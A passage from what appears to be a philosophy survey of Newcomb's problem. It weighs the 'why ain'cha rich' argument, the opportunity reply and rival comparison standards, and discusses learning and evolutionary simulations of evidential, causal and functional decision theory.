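We could run such a series in practice by filling boxes at a fixed rate, regardless of what anyone was likely to do. EDT would then also recommend taking both boxes, because an agent's choice would be no evidence about the contents. A one-boxer can therefore accept that two-boxers would win this series but deny that it is a series of Newcomb problems. A causal decision theorist can agree, since she uses the series only to compare the two acts given the boxes the agent actually faces.

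### What learning and selection favour

Researchers have also run repeated games on computers, usually with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different acts, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards those that have brought high rewards. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied standard reinforcement learning algorithms to Newcomb's problem and found that the algorithms ended up making the choice that maximised expected utility.

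A program that averages the past payoffs of each act will learn to take one box if one-boxing has been followed by more money. Whether one-boxing is followed by more money depends on what the predictor forecasts. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies a predictor that forecasts the program's policy, meaning its probability of taking one box, rather than the particular act it goes on to take. The opaque box holds 10 units of reward or nothing, and the transparent box holds 5. If the program takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p.

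The program's average reward per play is then

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

A program earns 10 if it always takes one box and only 5 if it always takes both, so always taking one box is the best policy. Yet a program that learns the value of each act will move away from that policy. Suppose it takes one box 80% of the time. One-boxing then earns 8 on average and two-boxing earns 13, because the program draws both acts from the same policy and so finds the box full equally often whichever act it takes. It therefore starts taking both boxes more often. By the time it takes one box only 20% of the time, one-boxing earns 2 and two-boxing earns 7, so it keeps moving toward two-boxing even though its total reward is falling.

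Bell and colleagues proved a general result about this. Suppose a program keeps exploring, its estimates of each act's value become accurate, and it increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate. If it settles on any policy at all, the policy must be ratifiable, which means that every act it selects is the best one available given that the program is following that policy. In their Newcomb game, the only such policy is always to take both boxes. (A program that stopped exploring could stay with one box indefinitely, since it would never find out what taking both paid.)

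They also note that most versions of the problem have a predictor who forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and an agent who cannot randomise unpredictably. This is an ordinary learning problem in which reward depends on the act, so standard methods can find the act with the higher average reward, which is one-boxing in the running example. Similar learning methods can therefore lead to either answer, depending on whether the predictor forecasts the act or the policy behind it.

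The answer also changes if a program compares whole policies instead of acts. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested such a program in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents who lack good grounds for assigning probabilities to some possibilities and who choose the policy with the best worst-case expected value. In the study's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy a reads the program's probability p of taking one box and forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2a − 1) + (1 − a).

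The expected payoff of a policy is therefore

10 × [p(2a − 1) + (1 − a)] + (1 − p).

The average payoff rises with p, the probability of taking one box, when the predictor's accuracy a is greater than 0.55, and falls with p when a is lower. At 90% accuracy, always taking one box pays $9 on average, compared with $2 for always taking both. Averaging over 1,000 episodes, Aryal and colleagues found that the program consistently chose the best policy on each side of the threshold. Lewis's formula gives the same threshold for a conflict between EDT and CDT, since the transparent box is worth a tenth of the full opaque one.

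The program learned nothing over the many episodes of this test. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start, so it could calculate the best policy before its first play. They call taking one box the optimal action and report that their agent does better than one following CDT. The calculation does show that its policy earns more, but the program ranked policies on the assumption that the box's contents depend on the policy. A causal decision theorist does not accept ranking policies this way as a method for choosing an act once the box is full or empty.

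In evolutionary simulations, many programs compete, rather than one program learning. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, compared CDT with functional decision theory (FDT), which holds that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. In one game, both boxes were transparent, and the predictor put the larger prize in its box only if it expected the agent to leave the smaller prize behind on seeing both boxes full. FDT agents left the smaller prize behind when the predictor was accurate enough to make this profitable, while CDT agents always took everything.

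The simulation began with 3,000 agents, half FDT and half CDT, who played 100 rounds in each of 100 generations. The prizes were 10,000 and 1,000, and the predictor was 99% accurate. After each generation, agents with high earnings were more likely to reproduce and agents with low earnings were more likely to die. An FDT agent expects 9,910 per round and a CDT agent expects 1,100, so FDT spread quickly. Even when Topper started with only CDT agents, random mutation introduced FDT agents and the population reached the same composition within 200 generations.

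Topper then drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, and FDT agents took over in three of the first six runs. If the predictor is too inaccurate or the smaller prize is too large, leaving the smaller prize behind doesn't increase average winnings. FDT agents then behave just like CDT agents, so they have no advantage.

Topper hoped to settle the matter empirically, but a causal decision theorist can work out the same expected earnings and predict the same winner. The simulation selects types of agent by what they earn over many games in which the predictor responds to their type, so it is good evidence about which disposition would spread under those conditions. A causal decision theorist who sees both prizes in front of her can agree that her type is dying out and still ask what she would gain by leaving the smaller one.

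Saying that a rational agent maximises reward does not help either, because someone has to decide how to calculate the reward. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld 2019) considers an agent who makes a single decision and receives a score from an overseer. If the overseer looks at the money the agent actually won, the agent's choice depends on whether she uses EDT or CDT to predict her score. If the overseer sees only the act and has to estimate its value, the choice depends on how the overseer makes that estimate. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who maximises her score will then take one box if the overseer scores acts by their evidential value and both if it scores them by their causal value. No number of further plays would show the overseer which method to use.

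## The argument from average winnings, premise by premise

One-boxers have long teased two-boxers about the difference in their winnings. Lewis reports the taunt as "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", and philosophers still call the argument behind it "why ain'cha rich". Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, calls it probably the most popular argument for taking one box (Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*). The taunt needs premises to become an argument against CDT, and philosophers have tried different ones.

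### Ahmed and Price's four steps

The version that later writers often discuss comes from Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes it with small changes. In paraphrase, it runs:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that it does.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
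4. So CDT commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

None of these four steps mentions rationality, so Ahmed and Price need a fifth: if everyone knows that a strategy will do better on average, it is rational to play it, even if it is irrational according to CDT. Weatherson denies that this follows from the other four.

Causal decision theorists accept the first two steps but object that the phrase "does better" is ambiguous. It could mean that people who take one box end up with more money than people who take both, which is true. It could also mean that taking one box leaves a person with more money than she would have had by taking both. This is false, because on every play it leaves her with $1,000 less. The averages establish only the first claim, and one-boxers have to explain why that claim is enough to settle what an agent should do.

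### Whose average it is

Ahmed and Price write about the average return to acts, Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, about the average return to agents who follow a theory's advice, and Weatherson about the average return to the theories themselves. In the standard Newcomb problem these averages are the same, because followers of EDT take one box, followers of CDT take both, and the predictor is equally accurate for everyone.

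The figure for one-boxers as a whole may not apply to somebody who acts out of character. Suppose the predictor works by finding out which theory a person follows, and a lifelong follower of CDT takes one box on a whim. Nine in ten one-boxers find a million, but hardly any one-boxers who follow CDT do, because the predictor expected them to take both. If she knows how the predictor works and which theory she follows, she should expect an empty box whatever she does, and even according to EDT she should take both. So the 90% is relevant to her choice only if it still holds given everything she knows about herself. Ahmed and Price also think that the choice of population matters. They object, among other things, that a rival argument by Frank Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts.

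If the average belongs to a theory, it supports a different conclusion. Weatherson says it shows which theory an agent would have done best to adopt originally, and causal decision theorists can agree with that. Schwarz says everyone accepts that a person should decide not to care about what would happen if she acted otherwise, when she can make that decision before the prediction. But the agent in a one-shot choice acts after the prediction has been made. Ahmed and Price use the word "strategy" in their last step, which makes it easy to miss the difference between what would have been good to adopt and what to do now.

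### Foreseeable to whom

Whether one-boxing foreseeably does better depends on what the person making the forecast knows. An observer who knows only what each person will choose expects the one-boxers to leave with more. A friend who has looked inside the opaque box foresees that the agent will get $1,000 more by taking both. The agent knows how accurate the predictor is but not what is in the box. She expects $900,000 if she takes one box and $101,000 if she takes both.

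The friend's view does not support one-boxing, and the observer's view would support it in too many cases. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the larger one only for people it expects to leave the thousand behind. An observer outside the room can foresee that those people will be richer. But under both EDT and CDT, someone who can see what is in both boxes should take both, so an evidential decision theorist cannot treat the observer's forecast as decisive.

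Ahmed avoids this problem in his 2014 book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. According to Schwarz, Ahmed counts an outcome as foreseeable only if the agent could foresee it from the evidence she has when she chooses. Someone looking at an empty transparent box cannot foresee getting a million, whatever she does.

This is a sensible restriction, but it exposes the argument to Schwarz's charge of circularity. Wells shows how short the circle is by restating the argument in terms of expected return:

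- One-boxing has the highest expected return.
- An option is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return.
- So one-boxing is the only rational option.

Expected return here is the evidential value V, so the second premise restates EDT, which causal decision theorists reject.

This premise seems obvious even to people who have never heard of EDT, and a one-boxer might cite that in its defense, adding that every valid argument contains its conclusion in its premises. But most people's experience of expected returns comes from lotteries, insurance and investments, where V and U are the same, and the premise seems just as obvious if "expected return" means U.

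### Winnings as evidence of rationality

Wells thinks one-boxers would do better to treat the difference in winnings as a fact that needs explaining. Followers of EDT are richer, on average, than followers of CDT. According to the argument, the best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not, so we should believe that explanation. This version avoids the circularity because it does not start from a definition of rational choice.

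Wells accepts that one-boxers end up richer on average but rejects the explanation. Suppose the predictor scans each person's brain and fills the opaque box if it finds a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. One-boxers are then richer because most of them have the property, and the predictor puts a million in front of people who have it. This is the opportunity reply, which Wells supports with a parallel case where the money depends on eye colour.

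He accepts that winnings can sometimes reveal something about rationality. In one of his examples, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and people can either take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and those who pay lose $2,000. Both groups get the same mixture of boxes, so the best explanation of the difference is that only the first group chooses sensibly.

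A further weakness of the explanatory argument is that both sides can deduce the winnings from the description of the problem, as Wells himself points out. Even if one-boxing is irrational, one-boxers will average $900,000, because the predictor responds to what people are going to do, whether or not it is wise. We should expect the same winnings on either view, so they cannot make one view more probable than the other. The same is true of the coin example, where we can tell without seeing the results that it is a mistake to pay for something we could have had for nothing.

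This also affects the most forceful passage in Ahmed's case for one-boxing. Ahmed grants that two-boxing is best given the agent's situation when she chooses, but says that this "looks beside the point". He thinks causalists have merely an intuition that it matters how things would be if the agent acted otherwise, and that they let it outweigh what he calls "overwhelming empirical evidence" that people who attend to such things consistently do worse than people who ignore them.

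Schwarz replies that the evidence comes from imaginary repetitions of the problem. He also turns the charge against evidentialists, who he says give up a guaranteed $1,000 merely because they have an intuition that it matters how things will be if the agent does act in a certain way.

Ahmed's charge is stronger as a demand for justification than as a report of evidence. He asks why an agent who wants money should base her choice on counterfactuals when people who do so have less of it. A causal decision theorist will answer that doing so gets her $1,000 more out of whichever boxes she is facing. She can point out that two-boxers do better in a series of games where the contents of the opaque box stay fixed. Ahmed considers this series in a footnote and objects that nobody can justify giving it special importance without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, but he thinks the same is true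 of the population Ahmed prefers, which groups people by the information they have when they choose. He concludes that arguments of this kind always beg the question when used to decide between theories.

### From many cases to one

Even someone who accepts Ahmed's population needs a reason to apply its average to a single choice. The one-boxer in Gallow's dialogue offers the principle that whatever is rational to choose once is rational to choose repeatedly, as long as the choice stays the same. She says that imagining a long series turns an uncertain choice into a practically certain one. If two-boxing were rational once, it would be rational every time, and someone who always two-boxes is almost sure to end up with less money than someone who always one-boxes.

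A two-boxer can accept the principle, since she already thinks that taking both boxes is rational in each of a series of separate rounds. The near-certainty doesn't change her mind, because it concerns how much money each kind of player will have, and she doubts that an agent can get the larger fortune by acting like the players who have it.

One-boxers have a better argument that does not mention a long run. Imagine an agent who wants only money and knows that nine in ten people who take one box find a million, while one in ten who take both do. Nothing she knows about herself makes her an exception, so she should be 90% confident of finding a million if she takes one box and 10% confident if she takes both. This confidence is about her own single play, just as a patient can be 90% confident of recovering because nine in ten similar patients recover, although she will have the disease only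 once. It would be odd to give up a 90% chance of a million for a 10% chance and an extra $1,000.

This seems to be the strongest case for the last step. It also explains why "those averages are about other people" is a poor reply. Causal decision theorists accept both percentages but deny that the agent is choosing between a 90% chance and a 10% chance, because they judge both options by her present confidence that the box is full.

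Schwarz admits that the argument is somewhat appealing, because it seems to be up to you which group you belong to. He answers with a parody, which argues that you should buy a first-class ticket because first-class passengers are all rich, most economy passengers are not, and you can choose your own ticket.

The parody shows that being able to join a richer group is not enough reason to join it. But a one-boxer has a good answer. A traveller already knows how much money she has, so her choice of ticket gives her no new evidence about it, and EDT does not advise her to buy the expensive one. The agent in Newcomb's problem does not know how much money is in front of her, so her choice is evidence about the amount.

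With that answer, the argument no longer depends on the idea that she chooses her group. She decides whether to be a one-boxer but not whether her box is full, and only people with a full box get the million. One-boxing is excellent evidence that she is one of them. The one-boxer must therefore either say that this evidential connection gives her all the control she needs, or explain why she should act for the sake of good evidence about something she cannot control. Either way, she is defending EDT directly, and the average winnings add little to her case beyond the two percentages.

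### Deadlock

Adam Bales reached a similar verdict in 2018, starting from a simpler version of the argument. In his version, the predictor is 99% accurate, so one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers about $11,000. The agent knows this before she decides. The conclusion is that it is irrational for her to take both boxes. This version draws that conclusion directly from what she knows, without Ahmed and Price's intermediate step about a foreseeably worse option. Bales asks what would justify that inference.

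Higher average winnings do not always indicate a better choice. Bales imagines people who know their own hair colour and must press a button marked "black" or "blonde". Pressing the matching button pays $1,000,000 to a black-haired person and $100 to a blonde one, and pressing the other pays nothing. If 99% of each group press the matching button, people who press "black" average far more than people who press "blonde", even though a blonde person who presses "blonde" has done nothing wrong.

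Bales therefore proposes that two people's winnings reflect the rationality of their decisions only if their circumstances are the same except for the decisions themselves and whatever those decisions make a difference to. A difference in hair colour violates this condition because pressing a button makes no difference to hair colour. In Newcomb's problem, whether the comparison between one-boxers and two-boxers is fair depends on what "makes a difference" means. If it means causing something, the comparison is unfair, because their boxes differ and their choices did not cause the difference. If it means being evidence for something, the comparison is fair. The argument therefore succeeds only for someone who has already rejected the causal reading, and with it CDT.

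He is equally critical of an argument for CDT based on the premises that rational choice depends on what difference our acts make and that making a difference means causing things. This argument assumes CDT, just as the opposing argument assumes CDT's rival.

Bales intends the condition to be neutral, but a one-boxer may doubt that it is. In ordinary English, making a difference to something means affecting it. Few people would say that Joe, who worries about which man is his father, makes a difference to his paternity by becoming an athlete. An evidential decision theorist might do better to reject the condition than to accept it with an unusual reading of "make a difference". She would then need another way to deal with the hair-colour case, but she has one. People in that case know their hair colour, and EDT tells blonde people to press "blonde".

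Lewis had called the dispute a "standoff" in 1981, for a different reason. Two-boxers say they end up poorer because the predictor rewards irrationality. Lewis asked whether one-boxers could at least agree that a predictor might do this. He imagined one who announces that it will now leave the million only for people it expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is taking one box, then taking one box is strong evidence of a million, which makes it rational according to EDT. The same happens if the choice is taking both, so the story contradicts itself. EDT counts a choice as rational because the agent expects it to come with a large enough reward. The result is a standoff because two-boxers can consistently give their explanation while one-boxers consistently reject it.

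In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) tried to find a case that would break the deadlock. In their case, a perfect predictor fills three crates according to which one it expects the agent to take. The amounts below are illustrative but have the structure the argument needs.

| | A predicted | B predicted | C predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take crate A | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
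| Take crate B | $1,001,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Take crate C | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |

Crate B never pays less than crate A and sometimes pays more, so an agent who knows she follows CDT can be sure that she will not take A, and therefore that the predictor did not expect her to. In the two remaining columns, C never pays less than B and sometimes pays more, so she can rule out B as well. She takes C and gets nothing, while people who take A get a million.

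Hare and Hedden agree that the original argument ends in deadlock. On Bales's account of their view, this is because each side can cite a comparison that its own choice wins. Two-boxers do better if we hold the contents of the boxes fixed, and one-boxers do better if we let the contents vary with the choice. In the crates case, CDT's choice, C, wins neither comparison. If we let the contents vary, people who take A do far better than people who take C. If we hold fixed the crates of someone who takes C, all three are empty, so C ties with the others.

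Bales replies that the deadlock never depended on CDT's choice winning. To show that taking C is irrational, one must show that the agent could have done better. No crate contained any money, so she could not have done better by the causal comparison, and only someone who has already set that comparison aside will fault her choice.

This seems to succeed in defending CDT against refutation, though it leaves the theory's supporters with less to be proud of. A two-boxer gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, while someone who takes C gains nothing. A person who has not decided between the two comparisons might therefore prefer A to C, since A does better on one and no worse on the other. But she would also have to consider B, because everyone who takes A and finds a million could have had $1,000 more from the crates in front of her.

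## Whether one-boxers and two-boxers face the same choice

The opportunity reply, that one-boxers earn more because the predictor offered them more, goes back to Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper. If it is right, comparing the two groups' winnings doesn't show which group chose better, because the groups had different amounts available to them.

### What the predictor puts on offer

In the running example, the opaque box is full for nine in ten one-boxers, so they choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. It is empty for nine in ten two-boxers, so they choose between nothing and $1,000. Two-boxers who leave with $1,000 have therefore taken the larger amount available to them, while one-boxers who leave with $1,000,000 could have had another $1,000.

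| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount in the two boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |
| Average amount left behind | $1,000 | $0 |
| Average winnings | $900,000 | $101,000 |

The one-boxers' lead of $799,000 is therefore the extra $800,000 that the predictor put in front of them, minus the $1,000 they didn't take.

Gibbard and Harper concluded that if a good predictor richly rewards the irrationality it predicts, irrational people will be rich. Lewis agreed, but preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since nobody's irrational choice causes the money to appear. In his view, two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. In 1999, James Joyce presented the reply as a conversation between Rachel, who takes both boxes, and Irene, who takes one. Rachel explains that she isn't rich because she isn't the kind of person the predictor expects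 to refuse the thousand, so the thousand was the most she was going to get, whatever she did.

Lewis's claim that the predictor rewards "irrationality" is stronger than the opportunity reply requires. The predictor looks for people who will leave the thousand behind, and if doing so is rational, the predictor rewards rational people. The opportunity reply shows how two-boxers could be choosing well and still end up poorer, but it doesn't show that taking both boxes is rational.

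### Bluecomb and Coin Toss

Wells supports the reply with a game he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a reliable observer who looked at the agent yesterday filled them. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the observer judged that the agent has blue eyes, and is empty otherwise. Two people play once a month. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, always takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue becomes much richer than Green, despite leaving $1,000 behind in the other box every month.

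Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to take one box in this game and other people tend to take both. One-boxers will then be richer on average, but the fact that most of them have blue eyes obviously explains this better than the claim that one-boxing is rational.

Wells does think that average wealth can be a sign of good choices. It is one in his game Coin Toss, where some people pay for a box they could have had for free. A fair coin determines what the boxes contain, so worse boxes can't explain why the people who pay end up poorer. Wells concludes that we can infer rationality from wealth only when the groups we compare face the same mix of circumstances (what we have been calling states).

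Both examples fit this rule, but they fit EDT equally well. In Coin Toss, paying for the box is not evidence about how the coin landed, so the agent should not pay under either EDT or CDT. In Bluecomb, an agent who knows her eye colour should take both boxes under either theory. The agent's choice is not evidence about her circumstances in either game, so neither game can show that she should ignore such evidence when she has it. Wells offers a more complicated game, Newcomb Coin Toss, to address this, though Ahmed disputes it in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* (2020).

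### Eye colour and the prediction

Evidentialists reply to Bluecomb that people know their eye colour before they choose, whereas nobody in Newcomb's problem knows what the predictor forecast. Wells makes the same observation in a footnote. Once Green knows that her eyes are green, taking one box can't give her evidence that they are blue.

We can test this answer by considering an agent who lacks this knowledge because she has never seen her own eyes. She knows that the observer filled the box for 90% of the people who take one box and for 10% of those who take both. The evidential values are, as before, $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, so EDT now advises her to take one. A two-boxer thinks that the agent would then be paying $1,000 for good news about her eyes, which is just as foolish as Joe choosing his career in the hope that Stu isn't his father. Anyone who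 still finds it obvious that this agent should take both boxes needs another reason for treating Newcomb's problem differently.

An evidentialist might ask why eye colour should correlate with the choice. Perhaps blue-eyed people feel a stronger urge to take one box. The agent could then notice whether she feels the urge, and after that her choice would give her no further evidence of her eye colour. Philosophers call this the tickle defence of EDT, and it deals with many realistic cases. But if the predictor in Newcomb's problem also relies on an urge that the agent can detect, then by the same reasoning she should take both boxes. A one-boxer therefore has to suppose that the predictor picks up something about the agent that she can discover only by choosing.

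Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop FDT, distinguishes the two games differently. In a passage quoted in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, he says you might envy someone's genes if the predictor rewards genes. But Rachel envies Irene only for her choice, and Yudkowsky thinks a rational person never envies someone else's mere choices.

This captures something that Bluecomb leaves out. A blue-eyed person can take both boxes and still expect a million, so the advantage in Bluecomb doesn't depend on what she picks. In Newcomb's problem, hardly anyone who takes both boxes gets the million. Still, the predictor has to respond to something that exists before the choice is made, such as the neural property in Wells's version, and a person who has the property and takes both boxes gets $1,001,000. Rachel can say that she envies Irene's brain. The property differs from eye colour because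 it goes so closely with the choice and because people don't know whether they have it. Both differences are facts about evidence that two-boxers already accept.

### Ahmed's argument from Frankfurt cases

Ahmed asks what it takes to lack an opportunity, rather than what the agent knows. He borrows his examples from the debate about free will. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a man called Black who wants Jones to do something, and who will force him to do it if Jones decides otherwise. Jones decides to do it on his own, so Black never interferes. Frankfurt thought Jones was still responsible for his act, although he had no alternative.

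In a later version, Jones is about to vote in the 2008 US presidential election, and Black has secretly put a chip in his brain. The chip can detect a pattern of activity that has to occur a few seconds before Jones could choose the McCain button. Ahmed describes four variations, which differ in what Black would do if the chip detected the pattern. In all four, the pattern never occurs, and Jones presses the Obama button without interference.

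| If the chip detects the pattern | What Jones can and can't do, according to Ahmed |
|---|---|
| Black makes Jones choose Obama | He can't vote for McCain |
| Nothing happens, since the chip only records | He can vote for McCain |
| Black resets the machine so that either button records a vote for Obama | He can press the McCain button, but he can't record a vote for McCain |
| The machine pays out money, and Black resets it so that either button pays an extra $1,000,000 | He can press the McCain button, but he can't press it without getting the million |

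The last variation is a Newcomb problem. The Obama button always pays $1,000, and the McCain button pays nothing by itself. By the time Jones presses a button, the pattern has either occurred or not, and he is $1,000 better off pressing Obama either way. But everyone who presses McCain gets a million. EDT recommends pressing McCain as long as the chip detects the pattern in fewer than 99.9% of the people who press Obama.

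Jones, who knows about Black's plan in this variation, presses Obama and gets his $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones can't say that he never had an opportunity to get a million. He could have pressed the McCain button, because nobody was going to stop him. He couldn't have pressed it without getting a million, because Black had ruled that out, just as he had ruled out a vote for McCain in the first variation.

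A causal decision theorist will object that the pattern hadn't occurred when Jones chose. If Jones had pressed the other button, with everything outside his causal influence held fixed, he would have got nothing. Ahmed accepts that Jones lacked an opportunity in this counterfactual sense. But he points out that in the same sense Jones did have an opportunity to vote for McCain in the first variation, since the chip had detected nothing and Black was idle. He therefore concludes only that people who think Black leaves Jones no alternative in a Frankfurt case can't use the opportunity reply in this version of Newcomb's problem.

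The argument is weaker when the predictor makes mistakes. Ahmed allows for a small chance that someone presses the McCain button and misses out. He compares this to Jones being in a room locked by a combination lock with 100 million settings, and says nobody could seriously claim that Jones has an opportunity to leave. But at 90% accuracy, one in ten one-boxers finds an empty box. Their situation is more like facing a lock with ten settings, and one could reasonably say that a person in that room has a chance of getting out.

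How unwelcome this consequence is depends on the two-boxer's view of free will. If she already doubts that Black removes Jones's alternatives, she can accept Ahmed's conditional and keep her reply. If she agrees with Frankfurt, she has to say that counterfactual opportunity is the kind that matters for rational choice. Ahmed sketches a reason to doubt this. In Frankfurt's original story, Black waits until Jones has made up his mind and then forces him if necessary. Jones therefore lacks even a counterfactual opportunity to do otherwise, and we still hold him responsible. Perhaps we should likewise hold the two-boxer responsible for being poor. But we blame Jones because he wholeheartedly did something wrong. The two-boxer wholeheartedly took an extra $1,000, and we would first need to show that this was a mistake.

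Ahmed also uses William MacAskill's example, in which the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million terminally ill children and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Ahmed thinks it is reasonable to blame someone who takes both. Many people will agree, but a one-boxer gives up almost nothing in this example. Even an agent who follows CDT should leave the gum if she has the slightest suspicion that her choice could influence the opaque box, so we may not be able to infer much from our reaction about a case in which she has no such suspicion.

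### Three standards for the same choice

Schwarz thinks an argument from average winnings is relevant only if everyone compared faces the same choice. He imagines a dinner for decision theorists. Guests who have endorsed CDT can order from a five-star menu, while guests who have endorsed EDT must choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but this is obviously not evidence for CDT.

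There are at least three standards for whether two people face the same choice. Ahmed says they do if they have the same information when they choose. Schwarz requires all the relevant facts outside their control to be the same, including what is in the opaque box. According to Schwarz, supporters of functional decision theory (FDT) look at whether the abstract problem is the same, so two people can face the same choice even if they see different things. He isn't sure how they would apply this standard in general.

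The version with two transparent boxes helps separate these standards. People who would leave the thousand dollars behind on seeing the other box full usually do see it full, while people who would take everything usually see it empty.

| Standard | Who does better when one box is opaque | Who does better when both are transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Same information | One-boxers | Two-boxers, by $1,000 |
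| Same facts outside the agent's control | Two-boxers, by $1,000 | Two-boxers, by $1,000 |
| Same abstract problem | One-boxers | One-boxers |

A two-boxer can use the transparent version to challenge an evidentialist. In Gallow's dialogue, Erica takes one box and Chloe takes both. Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier round with transparent boxes, in which both saw an empty box while a third player, Fred, saw a million and left the thousand behind. Erica agrees that Fred chose badly. Chloe then asks why Fred's wealth isn't evidence that he was rational, if Erica's wealth is evidence that she was. Erica answers that comparing her with Fred isn't fair, because he knew his box was full and she knew hers was empty.

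Erica's reply to Fred is also an opportunity reply, but she rejects that kind of reply when Chloe uses it against her. She therefore needs a reason to count a difference in what people know but ignore a difference in what is in their boxes. Supporters of FDT avoid this awkwardness because they defend Fred too. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* presents the case as a counterexample to the common view that EDT is the theory for people who accept the average-winnings argument.

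### Whether each standard assumes its own theory

Schwarz's claim that such arguments always beg the question applies to all three standards, and the arithmetic supports it. If we group people by their information, the average winnings of those who do A approach the evidential value of A. If we group them by the contents of their boxes, two-boxers win more in every group, which is the dominance argument again. If we group them by the abstract problem, we measure how well a policy pays across everything a person might see.

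Still, Ahmed's standard seems to have some support from outside the dispute, because everyone agrees that what is rational depends on what a person knows. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. Among people whose coin landed tails, those who bet on tails did better, and likewise for heads, so comparing people only when the facts are the same doesn't tell us how to bet. We have to weight the two groups, and the weights have to come from what the bettors knew. Schwarz's standard therefore gives an answer by itself only when one act does better in every group.

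But a causal decision theorist can accept all of this. She agrees that people with the same information and desires should get the same advice, but denies that we can find out which advice is good by comparing the raw winnings of those who follow it and those who don't. A doctor testing whether a drug works faces a similar difficulty. If a hidden weakness makes some patients both sicker and more likely to take the drug, those who take it may do worse even though it helps them, so the doctor would try to compare patients who are equally ill. This is a good reason to hold the circumstances fixed if we want to know what an act causes. An evidentialist will answer that the dispute is about whether rational choice depends only on what acts cause, so this argument does not refute Schwarz's diagnosis.

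Ahmed's standard also seems to count against the original argument for one-boxing. Weatherson notes that Ahmed rejects Wells's Newcomb Coin Toss because followers of EDT and CDT enter it with different beliefs about what they will do later. But in Newcomb's problem itself, followers of CDT expect an empty box and followers of EDT expect a full one. If different beliefs about one's own choices make a comparison unfair, this comparison is unfair too. Ahmed could reply that these beliefs differ only once people know what they will choose, and that before then their evidence is the same. That seems right for someone who is truly undecided, but it doesn't help with committed members of either camp, whose winnings one-boxers like to compare.

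A two-boxer might defend her standard with the could-have-done-better principle, which Paul Weirich discusses in his review of Ahmed's 2014 book. Under this principle, an option is irrational if the agent knows that some identifiable alternative would have left her better off, given her situation. The principle sounds reasonable whatever one thinks of Newcomb's problem, but Ahmed argues that followers of CDT violate a similar principle for sequences of choices.

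In his example, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if and only if the predictor expected one-boxing. Before opening it, the agent has to bet on whether the prediction was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25. With a 90% accurate predictor, betting that the prediction was right has an expected gain of $15, so she does. If she has taken both boxes, she ends up $25 ahead whether the opaque box is empty (she wins $25) or full (she gets $100 and loses $75). Had she taken only the opaque box and bet against the prediction, she would have made $75 in either case.

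Someone who takes one box and backs the prediction also ends up $50 behind the opposite pair of choices, so followers of EDT do no better by this measure, though they never accepted it. Weirich replies for the causalist that an agent directly controls each choice and only indirectly controls the sequence, so she should apply the principle to one choice at a time. This restriction is plausible, but it means that "I could have done better" isn't always a criticism, even for someone who holds the facts fixed.

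### Gallow's wealth received and wealth created

Gallow's dialogue is an attempt to say what connection between wealth and rationality a two-boxer can believe in. Chloe doesn't want to say that there is none, since the point of the game is to make money. She and Erica settle on a formula that lets them separate the long run a person faces from what she does in it. For any two acts A and B,

CER(A | B) = Σ_K Pr(K | B) u(AK).

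The "Chloe expected return" of A given B, written CER(A | B), is what A would earn on average in the long run that someone who does B should expect. It weights the payoffs of doing A by the probabilities obtained by supposing that the agent chooses B. When A and B are the same act, it equals the evidential value of that act.

| Long run faced by | Average from taking one box | Average from taking both |
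|---|---|---|
| Someone who takes one box | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Someone who takes both | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares the $900,000 that she makes in her long run with the $101,000 that Chloe makes in hers. Chloe makes the comparison within her own long run, between her $101,000 and the $100,000 she would have made by taking one box. The first proposal Chloe develops is that an act is irrational if the alternative would have earned more in the same long run. Taking both boxes passes this test, but taking one box fails because taking both would have earned $1,000 more.

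Erica's counterexample to the proposal is a game with a black door and a white door. A predictor that is 80% reliable puts $100 behind whichever door it expects the player not to open. Someone who opens the black door makes $20 on average, since the money is behind that door only when the predictor is wrong. Opening the white door in those same rounds would have made $80 on average. On the proposal, then, opening the black door is irrational, and because the doors are symmetrical, so is opening the white one. Chloe could accept that the game has no rational choice, but she is reluctant to.

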